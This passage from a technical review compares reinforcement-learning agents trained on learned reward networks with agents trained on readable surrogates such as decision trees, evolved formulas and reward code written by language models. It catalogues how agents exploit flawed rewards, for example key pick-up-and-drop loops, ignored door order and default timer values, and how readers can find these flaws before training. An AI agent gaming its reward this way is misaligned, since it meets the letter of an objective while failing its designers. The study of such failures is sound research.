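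All three terms are gold returns. $J_{\text{gold}}$ is the return of an agent that plans with the gold reward, $J_{\text{learned}}$ is the return of an agent that plans with the learned reward, and $J_{\text{random}}$ is the return of a random policy. If the gold-reward agent earns −400 per episode, the learned-reward agent −520 and the random policy −1,400, the ratio is 120/1,000 = 0.12. A ratio of 0 means that the learned-reward agent did as well as the gold-reward agent, and a ratio of 1 means that it did no better than the random policy.

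The table gives the median over ten repeats, with the best repeat in brackets. "Preference splits" are the cuts that most reduce the number of wrongly predicted preferences, and "variance splits" are the cuts that CART would make.

| Task | Gold reward | Network | Tree, preference splits | Tree, variance splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3 smooth terms | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
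| Chase | 3 smooth terms, 1 jump | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 11 smooth terms, 4 jumps | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

Replacing the network with the better kind of tree raised the median ratio by 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. On Follow and Chase, even the best of the ten trees did worse than the median network. Still, all these agents performed much closer to the gold-reward agent than to the random policy, even though the trees had only about 20 leaves.

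The negative ratios mean that some agents earned more gold reward with a learned reward than with the gold reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped. Their planner looks only ten steps ahead, so a reward that credits a good position early could help it find flights it would otherwise miss.

Trees grown with preference splits had less than half the regret of trees grown with variance splits on Follow, and about a third of it on Chase. This isn't evidence against using variance splits for distillation, where they are the likely choice. In these experiments, CART fitted trajectory scores spread evenly over the steps, whereas a network would supply a separate reward for every step.

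Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) report the same regret ratios in a follow-up aimed at aviation, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Despite the title, a program supplied all the preferences there too. They considered it too costly and complicated to collect enough labels from real pilots, and left that to future work. Bewley and Lecue did use labels from people, but they had no network for comparison.

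### A smaller gap on more complicated rewards

The tree's disadvantage shrinks from Follow to Chase to Land, as the true reward gains terms and discontinuities. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may compete better when the true reward is complex and nonlinear, but say this needs further experiments. Their explanation is partly plausible, since a tree fits a linear reward like Follow's badly but needs only one split to represent the altitude penalty in Chase.

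Land is harder to explain this way. Twenty leaves can't represent fifteen terms, so the tree must have left most of them out or covered them crudely. The gap may be small because few of the terms affect which flight is best. The networks' agreement with the gold reward on a common set of test flights was also lower on Land than on Follow, while that of the variance-split trees was higher. The regret ratio divides by how badly a random policy does, which differs between tasks, so this difference may account for some of the trend. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

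### Better predictions, worse flights

On two tasks, Follow and Land, the preference-split trees predicted preferences more accurately than the networks but produced worse agents. There are two likely reasons.

The accuracy was measured on the comparisons used to train the models. Each split in the trees was chosen to reduce the error on these comparisons, while the networks minimised cross-entropy, which also depends on the strength of each prediction. Bewley and colleagues also tested the rewards on 200 separate flights per task, generated with a planner of varying effort. On these flights, the networks agreed with the gold reward at least as well as the trees, and sometimes somewhat better.

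A tree can also rank every pair of recorded flights correctly and still leave the planner without guidance. Suppose a tree for Follow gives a reward of 1 per step within 50 units of the other jet and 0 beyond that. In a 20-step episode, a flight that gets within 50 units after 8 steps scores 12 and one that takes 12 steps scores 8, so the tree ranks them correctly. But a planner that uses the tree gains nothing by moving from 50 units away to 0, although the gold reward is 50 points per step higher at 0. The preference error stays at zero as long as no two recorded flights differ mainly in what happened within 50 units.

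Agreement with the gold reward on the test flights was a better guide to policy quality, but not a reliable one. For each task, Bewley and colleagues compared how all 30 learned rewards (ten networks and twenty trees) ranked the test flights. Rewards whose rankings were further from the gold ranking tended to produce worse policies. Someone choosing among distilled trees could use such rankings to discard poor candidates, but would have to run agents on the rest.

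### The 17-leaf Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues looked most closely at the best of their ten Chase trees, so its results are better than the method's typical results. The tree has 17 leaves, and an agent that planned with it earned slightly more gold reward than one that planned with the gold reward itself, for a regret ratio of −0.011. The tree splits on all four features of the gold reward, in directions that make sense, and its rewards correlated at 0.903 with the gold rewards over the agent's own flights.

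The most important cut is at an altitude of 50, exactly where the gold reward subtracts 100 points. The leaf below it contained only 30 steps from four of the 200 flights, less than 1% of the data. But in all 49 comparisons between a flight that had entered this leaf and one that had entered the neighbouring leaf above the threshold, the labelling program preferred the flight that stayed out of the low leaf. When Bewley and colleagues recorded 500 new flights with the finished tree, the agent dropped below 50 in only eight of them. Agents that used a variance-split tree had no such precise limit, and their low flights often failed to close in on the other jet.

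Here a small tree kept a rare penalty, which is reassuring for distillation. If a network had learned the full 100-point penalty, a split isolating 0.75% of the steps would reduce the average squared error by about 74, so CART would very probably make it. But another leaf mixes ordinary steps with a few very bad ones, and Bewley and colleagues think an optimal tree would split it again, perhaps at the same altitude.

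The tree did much worse on distance. The ideal distance is 20, but the tree's lowest split on distance is at 43.3. By the argument about leaf edges, an agent should stop at about 43, where the gold reward is 23 points per step lower than at 20. Yet the agent's regret was slightly negative.

One possible reason is a rule that lowers the reward when the distance is growing. The gold reward for Chase has no such term, so Bewley and colleagues count the rule as a sign of causal confusion, but they say it may have helped guide the agent. The short episodes may have helped too. In one flight they describe, the agent took 16 of its 20 steps to reach a distance between 43 and 73. An agent that barely reaches the best leaf has no time to idle at its edge, so the same tree might do worse in a task with hundreds of steps.

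During that flight, the tree's reward climbed step by step as the distance fell, then dropped sharply when the jet went below 50. A reader can list the cuts that produced the reward at every step. Bewley and colleagues know of no method that extracts such a compact explanation from a network.

### Less data, worse labels and a different agent

In practice, rewards are learned from fewer and less reliable labels than these. Bewley and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with fewer comparisons, fewer flights, random mistakes in the labels, and a labeller that gave too much weight to the end of each flight. They did five runs per setting.

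With either kind of reward model, cutting the data to a quarter caused no major drop in performance, and agents did not do significantly worse until around 20% of the labels were wrong. The networks stayed ahead in most settings, but their lead in regret tended to narrow as conditions got harder, and the trees' results varied less abruptly from one setting to the next. These patterns are the best support in these experiments for the idea that a simpler reward acts as a regularizer, but the support is modest because the trees mostly narrowed the gap without outperforming the networks.

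The type of agent can also change the ranking. On Follow, Bewley and colleagues replaced the planner with soft actor-critic, the model-free agent that needed about 50,000 episodes to match it. Of the three reward models, the variance-split tree seemed to give the best agents in short runs and the worst in long runs. The researchers did not have time to check whether this holds on other tasks. If it does, a crude reward might look good only because the test stopped early.

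### CartPole from two starting points

Kalra and Brown tested their trees in soft form and in a hardened form that uses only the most probable leaf. Their simplest task is CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. The gold reward is 1 for each step on which the cart is within 2.4 units of the track's centre and the pole leans no more than 12 degrees, and 0 otherwise.

They removed the signal that normally ends an episode when the pole falls, and ran every episode for 200 steps. If episodes end when the pole falls, an agent that gets the same positive reward for every step learns to balance, because longer episodes earn more reward. A distilled reward with no useful content could then pass as a success, so tests of distilled rewards should also use fixed-length episodes.

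Kalra and Brown fitted a tree with four leaves and a network with two layers of 16 units to the same 2,000 comparisons between clips of a random policy's behaviour. They then trained agents on each reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common model-free algorithm), using ten random seeds per reward, and tested them for 100 episodes per seed. They ran the experiment both with the cart starting near the centre, as usual, and with it starting at the edge of the permitted track, between 2.35 and 2.45. The table gives the mean gold return out of 200.

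| Starting position | Soft tree | Hard tree | Network | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| Edge of the track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

From the usual start, agents trained on the hard tree scored perfectly on every seed. The network's mean was lower, but three of its ten agents seem to have learned to balance and then lost the skill during further training (catastrophic forgetting), so the lower mean doesn't show that its reward was worse. The network's interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results and is less sensitive to such cases, was 179.5.

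All the learned rewards failed at the edge of the track. In the random policy's clips, the pole fell long before the cart could leave the track, so the comparisons gave almost no information about the cart's position. The agents learned to balance the pole but not to stay on the track. The network's mean return of 20.7 is higher than the trees' because of a few better runs. Its interquartile mean is 8.8, compared with about 8 for the trees.

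Kalra and Brown call this a silent misalignment problem, because the agent does the right thing for the wrong reason until its circumstances change. They could see the flaw in the tree before training any agent. The reward depends on only two inputs, so they plotted each of the tree's tests over pole angle and cart position, and no test marked the limits of the track. The network had the same flaw, but they found it only when they trained agents from the edge of the track. A tree distilled from that network would probably lack the track limits too, and reading it would reveal the gap just as easily.

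### Gridworlds made of digits

In the next tasks, each grid cell contains an image of a handwritten digit, and the gold reward for being in a cell is the value of its digit. The reward model's input is the 28-by-28-pixel image, not the value. Kalra and Brown scored the resulting policies on 100 grids per task, as a percentage of the best possible return.

They also compared their two kinds of leaf, labeled in the table as list leaves (a fixed list of rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3) and blended leaves (any value between a minimum and a maximum).

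| Digits in the grid | Leaves | List leaves, soft | List leaves, hard | Blended leaves, soft | Blended leaves, hard | Network | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 92.4% | 82.3% | 99.98% | 100% | 98.2% | 7.4% |
| 0 to 3 | 4 | 71.7% | 71.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 7.6% |
| 0 to 9 | 16 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% | 7.9% |

The soft trees almost matched the network with blended leaves but fell far behind with list leaves, because the list leaves didn't specialise. In the grids with digits 0 to 3, two leaves always returned 0 and the other two always returned 3, so the tree couldn't place the digits 1 and 2 between the extremes. Giving the tree a list of possible rewards made it worse. A regression tree fitted to a network's outputs doesn't have this problem, since each leaf's reward is an average that can take any value.

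These grids suit trees unusually well. The gold reward has only as many levels as there are digits, and every tree had at least one leaf per digit, so the trees only had to learn to recognise the digits. The four-leaf tree's tests were easy to understand. One separated 1 from 2 by the vertical stroke in the middle of the image, and another separated 0 from 3 by the cusp in the middle of the 3. In the 16-leaf tree, Kalra and Brown could make out only general tendencies, such as upright digits going one way and rounded ones the other.

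In one side experiment, Kalra and Brown trained a tree for the digits 0 to 3 on the true reward of each image instead of on comparisons, which is like distilling a perfect reward network. Its tests picked out much the same strokes and curves as those of the tree learned from comparisons. Kalra and Brown used this tree to check that preference labels didn't make trees less readable, and they report no returns for agents trained on it.

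### Two Atari games

The hardest tests were the Atari games Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. Kalra and Brown trained the reward models on stacks of four video frames, using an existing set of preference data. They compared the tree rewards with T-REX, an established method that uses a network with four convolutional layers. They then trained agents on each reward for 10 million steps, again with ten seeds and 100 test episodes each.

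Some of the trees' leaves were useless. In the first Breakout tree, both tests below the root sent every frame left, so only two of its four leaves ever assigned a reward. Kalra and Brown therefore trained a second set of trees with a balance penalty, which pushes each test to send about half of its inputs each way. The table gives interquartile means of the game score.

| Game | Soft tree | Hard tree | Soft tree with balance penalty | Hard tree with balance penalty | T-REX network |
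|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

The best tree reached about 60% of the network's score in Breakout and 37% in Beam Rider. By mean score, the soft tree with the balance penalty would come out ahead in Breakout, 83.5 to 58.3. But its standard deviation was 130.9, because a few very good runs raised the average while most runs scored far lower. The balance penalty helped in Breakout but hurt in Beam Rider, so it doesn't reliably improve results across games.

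In Breakout, the trees rewarded frames in which many bricks were already missing. The agent scores when the ball hits a brick, but Kalra and Brown found no sign that the trees detected these hits. Hits and missing bricks go together in ordinary play, so the agents' behaviour looked right.

In Beam Rider, one test in the tree gave the top reward of 1 to frames in which a shot seemed about to hit an enemy ship, and 0 to frames in which it had hit. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy ship explodes and when the player loses a life, and the tree seems to have treated the flash as a lost life. This hurt the agents trained on the trees, which moved to one end of the screen and never fired, so they survived but could not score.

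Some agents trained on the T-REX network did the same thing. The tree was no safer than the network, but its flaw was easier to find. For each of the tree's tests, Kalra and Brown sorted the frames by their probability of going left, and the frames at the two extremes showed the problem with the flash before any agent had trained. They couldn't diagnose the network's flaw until they watched agents trained on it play.

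In Beam Rider, agents trained on the network scored nearly three times as much as those trained on the best tree, yet the same failure occurred under both rewards. Someone who compared only their gold returns could wrongly conclude that the network's reward was sound and that distilling it into a tree introduced the failure.

### Why soft outputs often train better

Hardening did not reduce performance in CartPole from the usual start, or in the two-digit grids with blended leaves. The gold reward has two levels in both tasks, and a hard tree can reproduce them. With list leaves, however, hardening lowered the score on the two-digit grids from 92.4% to 82.3%. Soft outputs also did better with blended leaves on ten digits (97.3% against 92.9%) and, by interquartile mean, in three of the four Atari comparisons.

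Hardening causes some of this loss by making the reward less accurate. On 25,000 comparisons of unseen digits, hardening lowered the trees' accuracy from 97.8% to 94.9% for the digits 0 to 3, and from 90.8% to 81.8% for 0 to 9. Fitting a hard tree from the start can avoid this loss, because the fit then minimises the error of the reward that the agent will receive.

The other cause is flatness, which a better fit doesn't remove. Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard rewards for Atari were too sparse to learn from. A soft tree changes gradually around each threshold, and an agent can follow the change. The robot that stopped 2 metres from its charging station illustrates this. Suppose the tree pays 0.9 per step within 2 metres and 0.4 beyond. At a distance of $x$ metres, its soft version pays

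$$0.4 + 0.5\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(2 - x)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ sets how sharp the cut is.

| Distance from the station | Hard tree | Soft tree, $\beta = 5$ | Soft tree, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 4 m | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 2 m | 0.65 (the midpoint) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 m | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0 m | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

With $\beta = 5$, a robot that has just reached the threshold earns 0.25 more per step by going another metre, so stopping at the threshold is no longer its best choice. Going from 1 metre to the station adds only 0.003 per step, so a slight movement penalty would stop it at 1 metre. At 4 metres, the soft reward is as flat as the hard one. With $\beta = 1$, the reward rises all the way to the station and gives some guidance at 4 metres, but the cut at 2 metres almost disappears, so the rule "within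 2 metres" would give a reader a poor idea of the agent's reward.

Training the agent on the soft tree and giving people the hard one to read would defeat the purpose of training on a surrogate. The two trees can disagree, as the accuracy figures for the digits show, so the agent would pursue an objective that nobody has read.

### Applying the results to a distilled tree

A directly learned tree can do worse than a network for two reasons. Its few constant leaves may be too coarse to match the gold reward, or it may have learned too little from the labels. Distillation could help with the second problem, because the network supplies a reward for every step, but not with the first. The missing distance threshold in the Chase tree is a plausible example of the second problem. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few comparisons were relevant to it, and if a network had learned the ideal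 distance, distillation could transfer it to the tree.

How much each of the two reasons contributes to the loss is unknown. On Follow, the network's agents were as good as the gold-reward agent, so agents trained on a tree distilled from such a network could at best match them. The tree's coarseness is probably the larger problem there, because the reward is linear. On Atari, the trees may have been too small, too hard to train or both.

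None of these experiments clearly shows a tree's simplicity keeping an agent from exploiting a flaw that the network's agent found, and they offered little chance of seeing this. The aircraft networks made few errors that mattered, with median regret ratios between −0.030 and 0.014. In CartPole and Beam Rider, the networks did make serious errors, but the directly learned trees made the same ones because the errors came from the data. Trees distilled from those networks would have the same errors.

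Bewley and colleagues' experiments also differ from distillation in where the data came from. Each agent generated the flights on which its own reward model was trained, so the trees learned from labels for the behaviour they encouraged. A distilled tree would start from flights produced by the network's agent, and could overvalue states those flights never reached. The measured gap may therefore be smaller than distillation would produce. Kalra and Brown avoided this difference by fitting trees and networks to one fixed set of comparisons, and their gap on Atari was much larger.

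The aircraft set-up would still suit the missing experiment. The planner keeps no estimates of past rewards, and its model of flight came from random flying before any reward learning began, so giving it a new reward is much like starting a new agent. For each of the ten networks per task, one could fit a tree of about 20 leaves to the network's rewards on its own 200 flights, plan with that tree, and compare its regret ratio with those of the network and the directly learned trees. This would take no new labels. If the networks were trained on error-free labels, the comparison would mostly measure how much performance is lost in distillation. Testing whether distillation can also remove errors would require networks trained with more than 20% of the labels wrong, because the aircraft agents began to do significantly worse at roughly that level.

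## Agents trained on rewards written as formulas or code

A formula or a short program can represent rewards that a small tree can't, such as one that rises steadily with speed or one that depends on what the agent did earlier in the episode. As with trees, nobody seems to have trained agents on a formula or program distilled from a reward network. Researchers have mostly found formula and program rewards by search. Some scored candidates by the gold return of the resulting agents, and others by how well each reward separated an expert's behaviour from other behaviour. One group distilled networks into formulas, but the networks were learned training algorithms, not rewards.

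### Formulas selected by gold return

In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) evolved reward formulas alongside the agents that trained on them. Each formula combines the agent's observations and action using at most three layers of operations, such as sums, cosines, maxima and if-then gates.

LISR keeps 50 policies. In the robot tasks, half learn by reinforcement learning, each from its own reward formula, and the other half change only by random mutation and selection. All 50 add their experience to one shared store. After each generation, LISR ranks the policies by the gold return of whole episodes, but no policy receives the gold reward for individual steps. LISR keeps the formulas of the best learners and makes new ones by mutating them and swapping parts between them.

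Sheikh and colleagues compared the full system with each half on its own and with Curiosity, a neural method that supplements the environment's reward with a reward for transitions the agent predicts badly. They report the results as learning curves.

The full system did much better than evolution alone on three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper). On a fourth, Swimmer, both soon found the best solution. The learners that had only formulas failed on all four. The final policy can come from either half of the system, so it may never have trained on a formula.

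Formulas did better in four tasks with discrete actions. The full system came first on three and tied with Curiosity on the fourth, the game Catcher, although the abstract claims a win in every environment. In Catcher and PixelCopter, where the player steers a helicopter past blocks, the formula learners reached the maximum score without the evolutionary half of the system.

Curiosity is a weak substitute for a reward network. It doesn't try to predict the gold reward, and it failed on all four robots even though it also received the environment's dense reward. Its underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, normally learns such tasks from the dense reward alone, so something probably went wrong in the combination. In a simulated football game, the baseline was IMPALA, a standard method trained on dense rewards. All methods solved the scenarios with an empty goal, but IMPALA did better when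 three players faced a defender and a goalkeeper.

### A formula that ignores the state

Sheikh and colleagues print one of the evolved PixelCopter formulas, which uses 22 operations, compared with 5,634 parameters in Curiosity's networks. They don't claim the formula is interpretable, but they think it could be debugged, and they say it appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positions.

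In fact, the positions cancel out. The formula returns the smaller of two numbers. One is the action's code divided by 10. The other is 1 if two intermediate results are equal and 0 if they aren't. The first intermediate result is minus an absolute value, so it is never above zero. The second is either the square of the action's code or a number of at least 0.1, so it is never below zero. They can be equal only if both are zero, which requires an action code of 0, and then the formula returns 0 anyway. All 22 operations therefore reduce to

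$$R(s,a) = \min\left(\frac{a}{10},\, 0\right)$$

where $a$ is the action's code. If the game's two actions have the codes 0 and 1, as is common, this reward is zero at every step. The actions could earn different rewards only if one of them had a negative code, and even then the difference would be the same everywhere, whatever the helicopter is about to hit.

The formula learners did well in PixelCopter, but probably not because of this formula. LISR replaces formulas while the policies keep training, so the policy may have learned from an earlier formula. Selection by gold return may also have favored policies that happened to fly well.

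A short formula can therefore be very hard to read. Algebraic simplification like PySR's might not help here, because finding the problem depends on knowing which quantities can be negative. Changing one input at a time and watching the output would have exposed the problem within minutes. Anyone who plans to train on a distilled formula could run the same check and compare the result with the network's response to the same change.

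### Code evolved from an expert's behaviour

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, used a language model to write reward functions as Python code. The method starts from trajectories of an expert and of a random policy, and uses neither the gold reward nor a description of the task. It works in three phases:

1. The language model reads some of the trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions.
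2. An evolutionary search improves them. At each step, the language model receives the code of one function and some states that it scored badly, and rewrites it. The search keeps the functions that best separate expert states from the rest.
3. An agent trains on the best function. Its trajectories join the negative examples, and the search resumes.

The score in the second phase comes from AIRL, an established method for learning neural rewards from demonstrations. For a reward function $r$ it is

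$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D_r(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\big[\log(1-D_r(s))\big], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a|s)}$$

Here $D_r(s)$ is the estimated probability that state $s$ came from the expert, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The score is high when expert states get high rewards and other states get low ones.

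Sapora and colleagues ran ten rounds of the third phase on simulated robots. The table gives mean gold returns over five seeds for agents trained on the resulting code, on the gold reward, and on two neural rewards, GAIL and AIRL, which both learn to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's.

| Task | Gold reward | Code by GPT-4o | Code by Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 expert trajectories | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
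|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The AIRL column is the most informative, since the search scores code by the same objective that AIRL uses to train a network. The code was clearly better than the network on Ant and clearly worse on Humanoid. On Hopper and Walker, the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The code's standard deviation on Walker, for example, was about 600. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the code did worse on Humanoid because the language model couldn't interpret the long lists of numbers that describe its state.

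They also used BabyAI, a set of gridworld levels with written instructions such as "open the door matching the key" and a sparse gold reward. With only eight expert trajectories per level and no new data from agents, agents trained on the code rewards had a higher success rate than agents trained on the gold reward on 7 of 20 levels, the same rate on 9 and a lower rate on 4. The largest gain was on a level where the agent must open a door in a given location, from 39% with the gold reward to 100% with the code reward. The largest loss was on the matching-door level, from 79% to 35%. The gains probably come from shaping, because the code can reward progress as well as success.

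GAIL did no better than the code on any level, even with 2,000 expert trajectories for each. This doesn't show that code beats a network given the same inputs, because GAIL's network received images of the grid, while the code received a table of the type and colour of the object in each cell.

Sapora and colleagues report only a single learning curve, averaged over three tasks in the Clock app of a simulated Android phone. The code they print for setting a timer is about 220 lines long, much larger than a tree with 20 leaves.

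A high score in the search didn't guarantee that an agent could learn from the reward. On a level with two doors, the first version of the reward code was correct, but agents trained on it got stuck. Sapora and colleagues then showed the language model whole expert trajectories with the reward at each step, and asked it for a reward that rises along them. Agents trained on the new version learned faster and performed much better in the end.

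### Programs with blanks for the amounts

A person can also write the program and leave the reward amounts to be learned. In the first example in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), an agent in a gridworld has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The paper's program lists the relevant events and when each is rewarded or penalized, but leaves five amounts blank. An algorithm then searches for amounts under which high-reward trajectories resemble an expert's, according to a neural network trained to tell the two apart.

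Some values for the blanks let an agent collect reward in a loop. Suppose that the reward is 0.5 for picking up the key and -0.2 for dropping it. An agent that keeps picking up the key and dropping it gains 0.3 each time and has no reason to go to the door. Zhou and Li rule this out with the constraint that the two rewards must add up to zero or less. They also limit the penalty for closing the door, because a harsh one could teach an inexperienced agent to avoid the door altogether.

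One demonstration was enough for agents to reach an average return of at least 0.8 out of 1 in this task, while GAIL stayed close to zero. The learned amounts also worked in a larger version of the grid.

To test whether the constraints were enough, Zhou and Li filled the blanks with random amounts that satisfied them, using three sets of amounts in each of three tasks. In the key-and-door task, agents still learned faster than with the environment's default reward, though more slowly than with the learned amounts. In a second task, they learned more slowly than with the default reward. In the hardest task, a maze with locked and blocked rooms, they started well but tended to get worse with further training, so removing the loop that a reader can see did not make the rest of the reward safe to optimise.

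Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, show that the structure of a reward program matters as well as the reward amounts in it. They wrote a reward for finding a key in a set of rooms as a reward machine, a diagram of stages with a reward for each move between them. Agents trained on it with hand-set amounts had achieved nothing after 5 million steps. Adding counters, such as the number of doors opened before finding the key, produced better agents with the same amounts. Changing two of the amounts helped further, and learning the amounts from demonstrations worked best.

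A surrogate fitted to single transitions has no such memory, so it can't reward an event only the first time it happens unless the state records the earlier occurrence. The constraint carries over more easily. Someone distilling a network into a tree with one leaf for picking up a key and another for dropping it could fit the two leaf rewards to the network's outputs while requiring them to add up to zero or less. That would remove this loop, though the tree would match the network slightly less closely.

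### Copying a network into a formula

Goldie and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the whole distillation process. They used PySR to fit formulas to trained networks, trained new agents with the formulas in place of the networks, and measured the agents' returns. The networks were parts of a training algorithm, so the formulas changed how the agents learned rather than what they learned to pursue.

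The results got worse as the number of inputs grew. One network supplies a term in the training loss that keeps the policy from changing too much at once. It depends on only two underlying quantities, and its formula trained agents about as well as the network did. A learned optimiser with 8 inputs was harder to copy, and the attempt to copy one with 20 inputs failed completely.

Some of these failures are visible in the formulas. For the optimiser with 8 inputs, the formula fitted after training on a set of simple Atari-like games can never return a negative number, so it can only push an agent's weights in one direction. When Goldie and colleagues used it in new environments, the returns came out as invalid numbers. They don't trace the cause, but the one-sided updates are a plausible one. For the optimiser with 20 inputs, a formula fitted after training on the Ant robot is roughly

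$$-0.00041\,\big(1 + c \cdot \text{noise}\big), \qquad 0.26 < c < 0.35$$

It leaves out the gradient, which is the main thing an optimiser needs. A reward network for a control task can easily have more inputs than this (the aircraft tasks had 30 features), and a search that failed in the same way would return a nearly constant reward. An agent would learn nothing from that reward, though a reader could see why by looking at it.

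Goldie and colleagues capped their formulas at 40 or 60 nodes. They report in one sentence, without figures, that agents trained on the most accurate formula did better than agents trained on the one PySR selects by default.

For rewards, this is a reason to distrust the default choice, since a term that PySR drops for brevity may be a penalty that matters. But it doesn't establish that the most accurate formula is the best one to train on. Training pushes an agent towards behaviour that its reward overestimates, but it doesn't push the agent to make its optimiser's output large. The term in the loss is more like a reward, because each policy update is meant to reduce that loss, though only among policies close to the current one. Goldie and colleagues also fitted their formulas on synthetic inputs meant to be diverse. If the distillation data are narrow, the extra terms of a longer formula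 may fit them well and still grow steeply outside their range. It would be safer to keep several formulas of different lengths, measure their errors on broader data and train an agent on each.

Goldie and colleagues' other results offer little support for the idea that simplifying a reward removes its errors. They conclude that copying a network into a formula is unlikely to improve performance, contrary to earlier suggestions that formulas generalise better. When the original network was poor, the copies were poor too. Copying into a second network of the same size sometimes improved results in new environments, but copying into half-width networks led to larger drops in performance and smaller potential gains.

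### Which errors a reader could have found

Sapora and colleagues report two loopholes in their code rewards. On the level with two doors, the language model often wrote a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. On a level where the agent must move two balls into each other's rooms, the model sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. They say a relevant negative example can easily fix such errors, although the success rate on the two-ball level was zero under every reward they tried, including the gold reward. A reader could have found both loopholes by checking the code against the instruction, which specifies the order and the rooms. The LunarLander tree's missing test for vertical speed was harder to notice because the reader had no list of things to look for.

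The printed timer code has a flaw that the paper doesn't mention. It finds the requested time by looking for digits in the instruction and falls back to 60 seconds if there are none. If the instruction were to set a timer for half an hour, the code would therefore give the full reward of 100 for a one-minute timer. For "an hour and 30 minutes", it would reward a 30-minute timer. The demonstrations probably contained no such requests, so nothing in them would have led the search to correct this. A reader can look for every default value in the code and check which inputs lead to it, but the same flaw would be hard to find in a neural network.

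Comments can mislead a reader, however. In the reward that Sapora and colleagues print for the Hopper robot, one comment describes a bonus for negative values of two features, because the expert's states usually have them. But the next line adds twice the negative value, which lowers the reward, and a later line lowers it again. A value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 by only 2, so the code penalises the expert's usual sign more heavily. Agents trained with this method still came close to the gold return on Hopper, probably because the largest term rewards the feature listed as forward speed in the robot's standard observations.

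Reading a reward's code can also rule out a suspected exploit. One BabyAI reward gives 100 for facing the target object, which ends the episode, and otherwise $1/(1+d)$ per step at distance $d$. An agent that waits next to the object without facing it earns at most 0.5 per step, or 50 over an episode of 100 steps, which is less than the 100 for finishing. The same code would fail in a task that continues after the agent faces the object, because the agent could then collect 100 at every step.

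Recent work on rewards written by language models reports similar problems. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* sorts them into reward flooding, code that misreads the environment's meaning or interface, and, more rarely, weak shaping. It flags them using diagnostics collected while an agent trains, instead of relying on someone to read the code. Eureka, a well-known system for generating reward code, also relies on training. According to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), it gives a language model the environment's source code, has it write batches of candidate rewards and refines the most promising ones. Sapora and colleagues point out that Eureka needs the gold reward to evaluate the candidates. Someone who distils a reward network usually lacks a gold reward, so they have to rely more on reading the surrogate's code.

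| Flaw | What would reveal it before training |
|---|---|
| Picking up and dropping a key earns a net reward | Adding two numbers |
| The reward ignores the order of the doors | Comparing the code with the instruction |
| A request without digits means one minute | Following each default value |
| A "bonus" in the Hopper code lowers the reward | Working out the sign by hand, or plotting the reward against one feature |
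| The PixelCopter formula ignores the helicopter's position | Changing one input at a time |
| A correct reward leaves agents stuck between two doors | Probably nothing short of training an agent |
| Random amounts that satisfy the constraints produce agents that get worse over time | Probably nothing short of training an agent |

The last two flaws depend on how agents learn, which the code doesn't describe. Other exploits depend on the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems met an objective without doing what its designers wanted, attributes reward hacking to how an objective interacts with the environment, the encoding of observations and the actions available to the agent. A reader who has only the reward code sees only the objective. The collection recommends testing new objectives repeatedly and continuing to distrust them even after extensive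 experiments.
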